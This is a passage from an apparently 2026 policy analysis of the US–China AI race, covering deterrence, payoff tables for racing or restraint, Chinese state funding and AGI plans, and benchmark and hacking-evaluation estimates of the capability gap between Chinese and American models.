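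Hendrycks and colleagues say that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. If so, a commercial data centre could become a target even if its owner saw it mainly as a way to sell subscriptions. If companies widened the American lead by scaling faster, China would have more reason to attack their data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence of this kind might buy time but would be hard to sustain. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without enormous data centres. Improved security could stop spies and hackers, leaving missiles as the only threat. Both governments would also have to believe in the standoff and judge each other's progress correctly. A mistaken belief that a rival was hiding its most advanced training run could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

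Researchers at RAND have looked for less dangerous alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. Part of that preparation would be learning to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

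### If the other side races anyway

One reply to these warnings is that restraint works only if both sides show it. If the United States slows down alone, a country that takes fewer precautions may overtake it.

Suppose the stronger team in the Armstrong model example, with a capability of 1.5, insists on complete safety. Its score falls to 0.5, and the weaker team can win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the stronger team loses its lead, as predicted in the reply. But the chance of disaster is now about 30%, compared with 70% when both teams compete as hard as they can, because the weaker team can win without giving up as much safety. Whether the stronger team should accept this depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. At e = 1 they are equally bad, so the stronger team prefers to compete.

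Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the problem with a series of payoff tables for two countries. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assume and revise them as their argument proceeds. Each table shows the value of each outcome to one country.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
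|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the initial payoffs, racing is better whatever the other country does. With the final payoffs, each country does better to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. Taken literally, the final numbers favour holding back whenever the chance that the other country will hold back is above one in three, but the paper warns that only the order of the numbers matters.

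Their case rests heavily on the last revision, the added value of cooperation, which requires agreements that both sides can verify and enforce. Without that added value, a country does as well by racing alone as by mutual restraint, and does better by racing if its rival races, so it never loses by racing. Even with it, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that situation because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that an American race might convince China that it has to join in, whereas restraint would make a Chinese race less likely, but this is a claim about Chinese politics that a payoff table can't settle.

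Another reply is that a country with a wide lead can be more cautious. Aschenbrenner used this argument for staying well ahead of China, and the Armstrong model supports it. In that model, when information is public, the winner's safety rises directly with its lead, and in the two-team example a lead of 1 or more removes the danger. But faster scaling widens the lead only if China speeds up by less. The leader must also care enough about safety to use its lead to be cautious, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and they warn that an American monopoly might help a would-be dictator at home.

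Kreps argues for speed because she thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Shortening that period would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. AGI might then help keep the peace by simulating crises to show leaders how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs and other visible signs. A race makes this harder, because companies and states that fear losing have more reason to hide their progress. She concedes that a country may be at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. Her argument therefore supports openness more than it supports scaling faster.

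Armstrong and colleagues found that openness can be dangerous too, because a developer that can see a close competitor is more likely to skip a safety test. That is a different danger from starting a war by mistake, which a government is less likely to do when it can see its rival's progress. The uncertainty Kreps describes would last a long time if full AGI takes 15 to 30 years, as she expects. But Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period Kreps wants to shorten is almost over.

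## What the Chinese state funds and what it aims at

Calling Chinese AI "state-backed" could mean that the government supports companies so that they can sell software to factories, which would make China a commercial rival. It could also mean that the government is gathering chips and scientists for a single attempt at AGI, which would make the military case for scaling American AI faster much stronger. A state can give companies money, shield them from competitors, tell them what to build, or use what they have built, and China does some of these much more than others.

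### State money

OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" in March 2025, when the company was funded mainly by High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The description fits better now. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported in October 2026 that powerful state institutions had joined the company's second funding round. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and state investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round. They included the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Company registration records from November also list the two phone companies as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

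Over both rounds, state investors provided about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%. Tencent alone put in 20 billion yuan. China's national AI fund, which exists to carry out government policy, contributed only 1 billion yuan to each round. The other state investors may simply have wanted shares in the country's most famous AI company.

The money also bought little control, at least at first. In the first round, investors had to put their money into an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The national AI fund was the only exception, getting better terms than Tencent although it invested a tenth as much.

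State money also buys less computing power in China than it would elsewhere. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price, the state's 28.5 billion yuan would buy about 12,000 chips, while an American company could buy over 60,000 with the same sum.

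Other developers have different mixes of state and private investors. In March 2025, state investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, also called Z.ai. Moonshot AI, another leading start-up, raised its early money mainly from Alibaba, Tencent and venture capital firms.

The largest state funds pay for chips rather than models. China has set up three national semiconductor funds since 2014, with combined capital of about 687 billion yuan. The table compares the latest fund with other public and private spending.

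| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| China's third semiconductor fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| China's national AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | AI companies |
| State investors in DeepSeek's second round, 2026 | 28.5 billion yuan ($4 billion) | One developer |
| Alibaba's three-year plan, 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Cloud computing and AI |
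| US CHIPS Act manufacturing grants, 2022 | $39 billion | Chip factories in America |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | Capital spending, mostly data centres |

Alibaba's plan is more than six times the size of the national AI fund, and in a single year four American companies spent about 50 times what the fund holds. The two governments give chip factories roughly similar amounts of support, especially if the large tax credit for American chipmakers is counted. Washington buys shares too, and took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

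These figures understate Chinese support, because much of it never passes through a national fund. Charles Sun of Yale writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Some local governments hand out vouchers for computing time. They also run laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which Kyle Chan, an American specialist in Chinese industrial policy, considers important for basic research and training. State banks also lend to technology firms. Small and medium-sized technology firms owed 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, though most of them probably have nothing to do with frontier AI.

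China's government backs a serious AI industry, but the amounts it spends do not suggest that it is outspending American companies. Private money pays for most frontier AI in both countries.

### Protection at home and abroad

Chinese developers face little American competition at home. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and requires public chatbots to register with the internet regulator, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Domestic products also have an advantage in government purchasing. Sun reports that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products' prices as 20% lower when officials compare bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips partly because public-sector customers in effect require it.

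Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, which hurt the companies that train models. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have put those companies ahead of the chipmakers.

In 2026, Beijing also began trying to keep Chinese AI from leaving the country. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Officials then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed restricting who may fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Washington had imposed a similar limit in June, when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Two people familiar with the Beijing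 talks said Chinese officials feared that America would use one of those models, Mythos, against China.

### What the plans say about AGI

China's 2017 AI plan is mostly about industry. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan called for military and civilian researchers to share platforms and results, but it also made "Market-Dominant" one of its four basic principles, leaving companies to choose their own technology. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one of the plan's translators described it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot".

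The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI, appears in a box of research topics, where DigiChina translated it as "common AI". A less famous but more ambitious passage calls for combinations of people and machines whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But this too is one research topic among dozens, with no date or budget.

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims to put AI to use. The State Council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without having the world's best model.

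AI features much more in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, than in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, counted 52 mentions, up from six. *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The mention is half a sentence long. In Euclera's English version, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government encourages several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI, and concludes that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

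Costigan also thinks the half-sentence is the closest the plan comes to AGI, but another passage in Euclera's translation may come closer. Under brain science, the government promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", and "build" is a stronger word than "explore". But the item is listed with research on brain diseases, far from the chapter on computing power and large models.

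The plan's most urgent language is about chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, where it allows "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs. China depends on foreign suppliers in most of these industries. Officials who wanted AGI above all would also need the chips and software, but the list fits a fear of American sanctions at least as well.

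### Whether Beijing has pooled its computing power

The plan calls for a "nationwide integrated computing network". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in the DigiChina collection, explains that its purpose is to find data centres with spare capacity and send them work. Local governments have built many data centres in the wrong places, and state-owned companies often run small ones of their own. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in America. Sending scattered jobs to idle machines is useful, but a state-run attempt at AGI would need a huge amount of compute in one place, and the network would not give one laboratory a hundred thousand chips that work together.

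The plan commits only to feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the kind that would suit an AGI project, at a time when American companies were already building them. It also calls for the market to guide the construction of computing infrastructure, and gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technology on state projects.

DeepSeek's efforts to buy servers are further evidence against a state AGI project. If Beijing had pooled the country's best chips for its most promising AGI developer, DeepSeek would hardly need to raise billions from a food-delivery company and phone makers to buy servers at five times the foreign price. A state project could exist without DeepSeek, but it would lack some of the country's best researchers.

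Beijing influences what companies build. Sun argues that it makes the state's preferences the cheapest commercial option, without ordering anyone to build a particular model. Subsidies for Huawei-compatible software may shape a company's research for years. This influence is still much weaker than the control OpenAI implied when it called DeepSeek "state-controlled".

### What the army and security agencies can use

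The state has more power over Chinese companies once they have built something. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support the intelligence services, and a Chinese company cannot challenge such a demand in an independent court. OpenAI's warning that the Party could compel DeepSeek to act is therefore reasonable, regardless of who owns the company.

China's new Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems, according to Janes, a defence publisher. The army is already interested in commercial models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and defence industry, and that the company had provided services to military research institutes. Reuters later found references to DeepSeek's models in about a dozen army tenders from that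 year, and to Alibaba's in one.

A tender that mentions DeepSeek does not prove that the company is helping the army, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Chinese military researchers had earlier built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, and that was not evidence that the Chinese state backed Meta. The official's claim about services is more serious, but he gave no public evidence for it. The American military also buys commercial AI, but the main difference is that an American company can refuse to sell to it or take the government to court.

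Since early 2026 the Chinese government has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. That month the government issued rules that let it bar people from leaving the country if it considers them a danger to industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

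These limits are the strongest evidence that Beijing now sees private AI researchers as a national asset. They are weaker evidence of what it wants the researchers to do, since a government might restrict its engineers either to build AGI or to stop Meta from hiring them. Bloomberg connects the limits with the sale of Manus, after which officials worried about losing technology and talent to American buyers.

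The relationship is not always friendly. In September, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

### Adoption or AGI

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) makes the best-known case that China isn't racing. Chan thinks Chinese officials doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI soon and see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. He says nobody "won" the internet, and the countries that benefited most were those that used it well.

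Chan also finds that Chinese experts don't think the first country to reach AGI will win everything. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone else has shown it works. If officials agree with him, faster American scaling may show China what to copy more than it discourages China.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that Beijing pursues adoption and frontier research together because the sales and public support that come from adoption help pay for the research. It presents a good deal of evidence that officials are interested in AGI. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. The city published measures in 2023 that called for new paths to AGI, and Shanghai started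 its own programme in 2025. Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies.

The evidence shows that Chinese governments fund AGI research, which Chan accepts. It is weaker support for the claim that AGI is "central". A provincial competition with prizes for useful applications is very different from a Manhattan Project. The passages Jamestown quotes from the AI+ document are about AI in general, so it has to describe agents and scientific models as "AGI-adjacent". It also cites the Alibaba chief executive's statement that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party believes.

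Part of the disagreement is about translation. Chan thinks official documents usually use *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI, rather than AI that does one job. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University, disagree. They told Kuo in an interview, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that they and their colleagues have read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese term and "AGI" used interchangeably, often with the English letters in brackets.

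Hannas and Chang seem to have the stronger argument. Chan quotes a 2023 article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, and reads it as being about general-purpose AI. The article, however, says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as people do, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. But this does not establish that there is a race, because even if every disputed phrase means AGI, none of the three national plans sets a deadline or budget for it or puts an organisation in charge.

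The companies state their aims much more clearly than Beijing does. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, and he repeatedly told investors the same in May 2026, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba have similar ambitions. The state investors who joined DeepSeek's second round put 28.5 billion yuan into a company that says it is trying to build AGI. They may have had other goals, so their investment doesn't show that Beijing has decided to race for AGI.

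The Chinese state's priorities could also change. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly attributes China's focus on other kinds of progress to constraints on its AI industry. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to favour cheap, efficient models and practical uses. That reason will disappear if Chinese factories eventually make enough of these chips.

Chan proposed three signs that Beijing had begun to sprint: importing as many American chips as possible, centralising compute, and keeping its best models closed. He saw none of them in February 2026. By December, chip imports were still restricted and there was no public sign of centralised compute, but the evidence on closed models had become mixed.

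Beijing has prepared the legal means to keep future AI models in China but has hardly used them so far. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the transfer abroad of some models, agents and technology for computing clusters, but would exempt anything already released as open source and let foreigners keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. In July, leaders of Chinese labs had reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Shanghai AI conference where Xi again praised open source.

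Chan's signs would reveal a sprint but might miss a slower programme. A government that expected AGI in the 2040s could sensibly refuse Nvidia's chips, build up Huawei and publish its current models. It might also take another technical route. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, describes efforts in that city to reach general AI by giving systems experience of the real world. Such work may need fewer giant data centres than training ever larger language models.

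### How a secret programme might show itself

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Outsiders could detect a secret AGI programme in the same way, if leading researchers left DeepSeek or Alibaba, stopped publishing and did not turn up at another company. The new travel limits make such a programme harder to detect, because foreigners will meet fewer Chinese researchers whether or not one exists.

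The programme would also need chips and electricity. Satellite images can show large data centres and their power lines, but not what the computers inside are doing. Investigators could look for smuggled chips that never reach a known company, or military tenders for very large training clusters. American export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips explain high server prices well enough without a hidden buyer taking much of the supply.

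*China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes a database and a prototype "watchboard" for systematically tracking, and perhaps forecasting, Chinese AI developments. The system relies on collected information, so it would work best for projects that leave traces in papers, contracts or job advertisements.

Chan argues against the existence of a secret AGI programme by pointing out that Chinese officials and executives talk about AGI openly and that public institutes have it in their names. This is weak evidence, since a government can allow open research and also run a secret project. The chip shortage is a better reason to doubt that such a programme exists. A secret laboratory big enough to compete with OpenAI would have to take a noticeable share of China's advanced chips from companies that constantly complain about not having enough.

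No public evidence of a secret programme has appeared, and the American officials who looked into Altman's claim in 2017 found none. But public sources show only part of what happens in China. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the Chinese race to superintelligence a fiction, acknowledged that he had no view into China's defence sector. The post translates an article from the Chinese army's newspaper about how AGI would change war. The article shows that the idea of AGI in warfare has reached the army, but it does not establish that a programme exists, because military writers discuss many weapons that their governments never build.

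## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, though some popular rankings show almost no gap. The competitiveness argument's second premise, that China is close behind, is therefore broadly right. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's further claim that the American lead keeps narrowing.

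### Points and months

A capability gap in points is the difference between two models' scores today. A gap in months, or lag, is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. If a Chinese model released in December matches an American one from April, the lag is eight months, however good the newest American model is.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale because any single benchmark is narrow. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. At that rate, the best score rises by about 9 points in eight months (14 × 8/12).

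The lag can also be expressed in terms of the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an eight-month lag is 2.22 doublings, which means the leading model can complete tasks about 4.7 times as long. The table converts several lags in this way, assuming that the best American model can complete tasks that would take a person 24 hours.

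| Lag | Index points | Ratio of task lengths | Longest task for the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 2.2 | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.6 hours |
| 8 months | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 hours |
| 12 months | 14.0 | 10 | 2.4 hours |

An eight-month lag could mean that an American model can finish programming tasks that take a person three working days, while a Chinese model can't finish a one-day task. This estimate is rough because METR's tasks are mostly software and the two countries' models may not gain skills in the same order.

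When progress speeds up, Chinese models can fall further behind American ones in scores even as they trail by fewer months. Suppose American models start to gain 28 points a year instead of 14, while Chinese companies cut their lag from eight months to six. The lag shrinks by a quarter, but the difference in scores grows from about 9 points to 14. Such a speed-up may already be happening. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026) reports METR's finding that by October Anthropic's models were improving at perhaps twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before METR published the finding.

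Some of China's past progress looks less impressive because the frontier has sped up. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI also found that the frontier began to move almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the older rate, the frontier rose 8 or 9 points in 14 months, about as much as it now rises in seven. China's lag in months could therefore have halved without its models getting any closer in ability.

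### The US government's tests

The estimate that Washington quotes most often comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. To compare models, CAISI assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It finds the abilities that best fit all the results and reports them on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

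DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so a 460-point difference multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on seven of the benchmarks. It also includes GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai) that CAISI tested later.

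| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 | Not tested |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| Olympiad and research science (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
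| Graduate science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |

On the first three benchmarks, DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by at least 33 points. On the others, including two more mathematics contests, it trails by at most seven. The mathematics contests are now too easy to separate the best models. Two of the three hard benchmarks are not public, so developers cannot easily train their models on the questions.

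DeepSeek's report, which used benchmarks the company had chosen, made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI abroad, but its methods leave limited room for that to affect the result.

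The eight-month figure still depends on how CAISI weights the fields. The five fields count equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so two of DeepSeek's three worst results made up two-fifths of the weight in its total score. Someone who needed help only with mathematics would notice almost no lag.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put Zhipu's June model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The six-month gap is two months smaller than the one in the DeepSeek evaluation two months earlier, but the two evaluations aren't directly comparable. The GLM-5.2 evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model did worst. CAISI also used a prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics contests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. On PortBench, GLM-5.2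 did no better than DeepSeek's model.

### Epoch's longer record

Epoch AI's figures go back to 2023, so they are more useful for judging a trend. Epoch found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Every model at the frontier during that period was American. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last time the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal.

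In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, about 9 points higher. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. At the trend of 14 points a year, a 9-point gap also equals about eight months.

Measures of the gap do not always agree. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. They found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in their previous study in October. But the average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate. The two results probably differ because the frontier rises in jumps, so an open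 model can match a closed one from four months earlier just after a new closed model has moved far ahead.

For the same reason, the lag can fail to reflect a breakthrough. If an American company released a model tomorrow that was twice as capable as any other, the difference in scores would grow, but the lag would stay the same that day because the date when American models passed the current Chinese level would not have changed.

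### Why Kimi K3 looked level

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible part of websites. In the general text ranking, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, and cost 40% less.

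Users can judge whether a web page looks good or an answer reads well. They are much less able to judge a difficult proof, and few ask for one. Arena therefore measures something customers care about, but two models can tie on it even when only one can do the hardest work.

Reports of a gap of a few per cent can also mislead. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena in March. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two Arena ratings is meaningful. Both models scored around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing how often users preferred each model.

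The financial research group Bloomberg Intelligence found that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October it was about 3%, the lowest on record, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Percentages like these tend to fall as scores approach the maximum. If the American model's score rises from 90 to 98 out of 100 and the Chinese model's from 81 to 95, the gap falls from 10% to 3%, but the Chinese model goes from making about twice as many mistakes as the American one to making two and a half times as many.

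The pseudonymous writer scaling01 calculated how far Kimi K3 lags behind the US frontier on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index covers more kinds of ability and accounts for how hard each benchmark is. Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

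The benchmarks Moonshot chose also favored its own model. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but 24 of them tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or serious mathematics. Even with this selection, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's newer Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

All these estimates are less precise than they look. scaling01 gives Kimi K3 a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The interval's width of 4.3 points equals nearly four months of progress at the usual rate, so the difference between a four-month lag and a six-month lag may be noise. Epoch has since adopted a new statistical model, partly to estimate this uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

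A past lag also does not predict how long catching up will take. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend and estimated that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Someone could truthfully call China either five or 11 months behind on the same evidence.

### Hacking tests since July

Governments pay particular attention to hacking, and two have tested models' ability to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used 70 tests of narrow skills and found that open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on attacks that require many steps.

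Kimi K3's results show how much the length of the task matters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment also included a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

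Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. That is a large difference for a company deciding which model to buy. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try repeatedly, although the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures.

Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. The two models performed about equally, which implies a lag of about four months. Neither completed the hardest network. UK AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July. This result suggests that scaling01's forecast was too pessimistic about China, at least in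 hacking.

Some observers expect the lag to grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in late November, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The best evidence that the lead is narrowing is that the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3's lag was near the low end of the range since 2023, and open models' lag behind closed ones grew slightly.

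### Unreleased models, copying and cost

Testers mostly compare public models, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but ordinary customers only got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June. For those three and a half months, a comparison of public models would have missed the best American one. scaling01 also thinks that more thorough safety testing delays American releases by perhaps a month. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so one cannot simply add these delays to the measured lag. If Beijing does limit foreign access to its companies' best models, outsiders will find the gap much harder to measure.

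Copying American models may explain why Kimi K3 did so well on standard benchmarks and so badly at exploiting software. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder notes that the hacking results fit the accusation. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Copying does not make the measured gap wrong, because a factory or hacker can use a copied skill as well as an original one. Copying matters more for forecasts, since a company that learns mainly from American models will have trouble overtaking them.

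The capability scores don't include cost, on which Chinese models often do better. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that was similar in both ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. List prices alone would not have shown this, because DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input text but less for the text the model writes, and models differ in how much they write to solve a problem.

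A low price does not prove that Chinese engineers get more out of each chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 provides strong evidence that they do. Kimi K3 is very large, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and it generally uses more computation than American models to reason through a problem. Anthropic concedes that China could still win customers with cheaper, slightly weaker models.

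### Reassurance and alarm from the same figure

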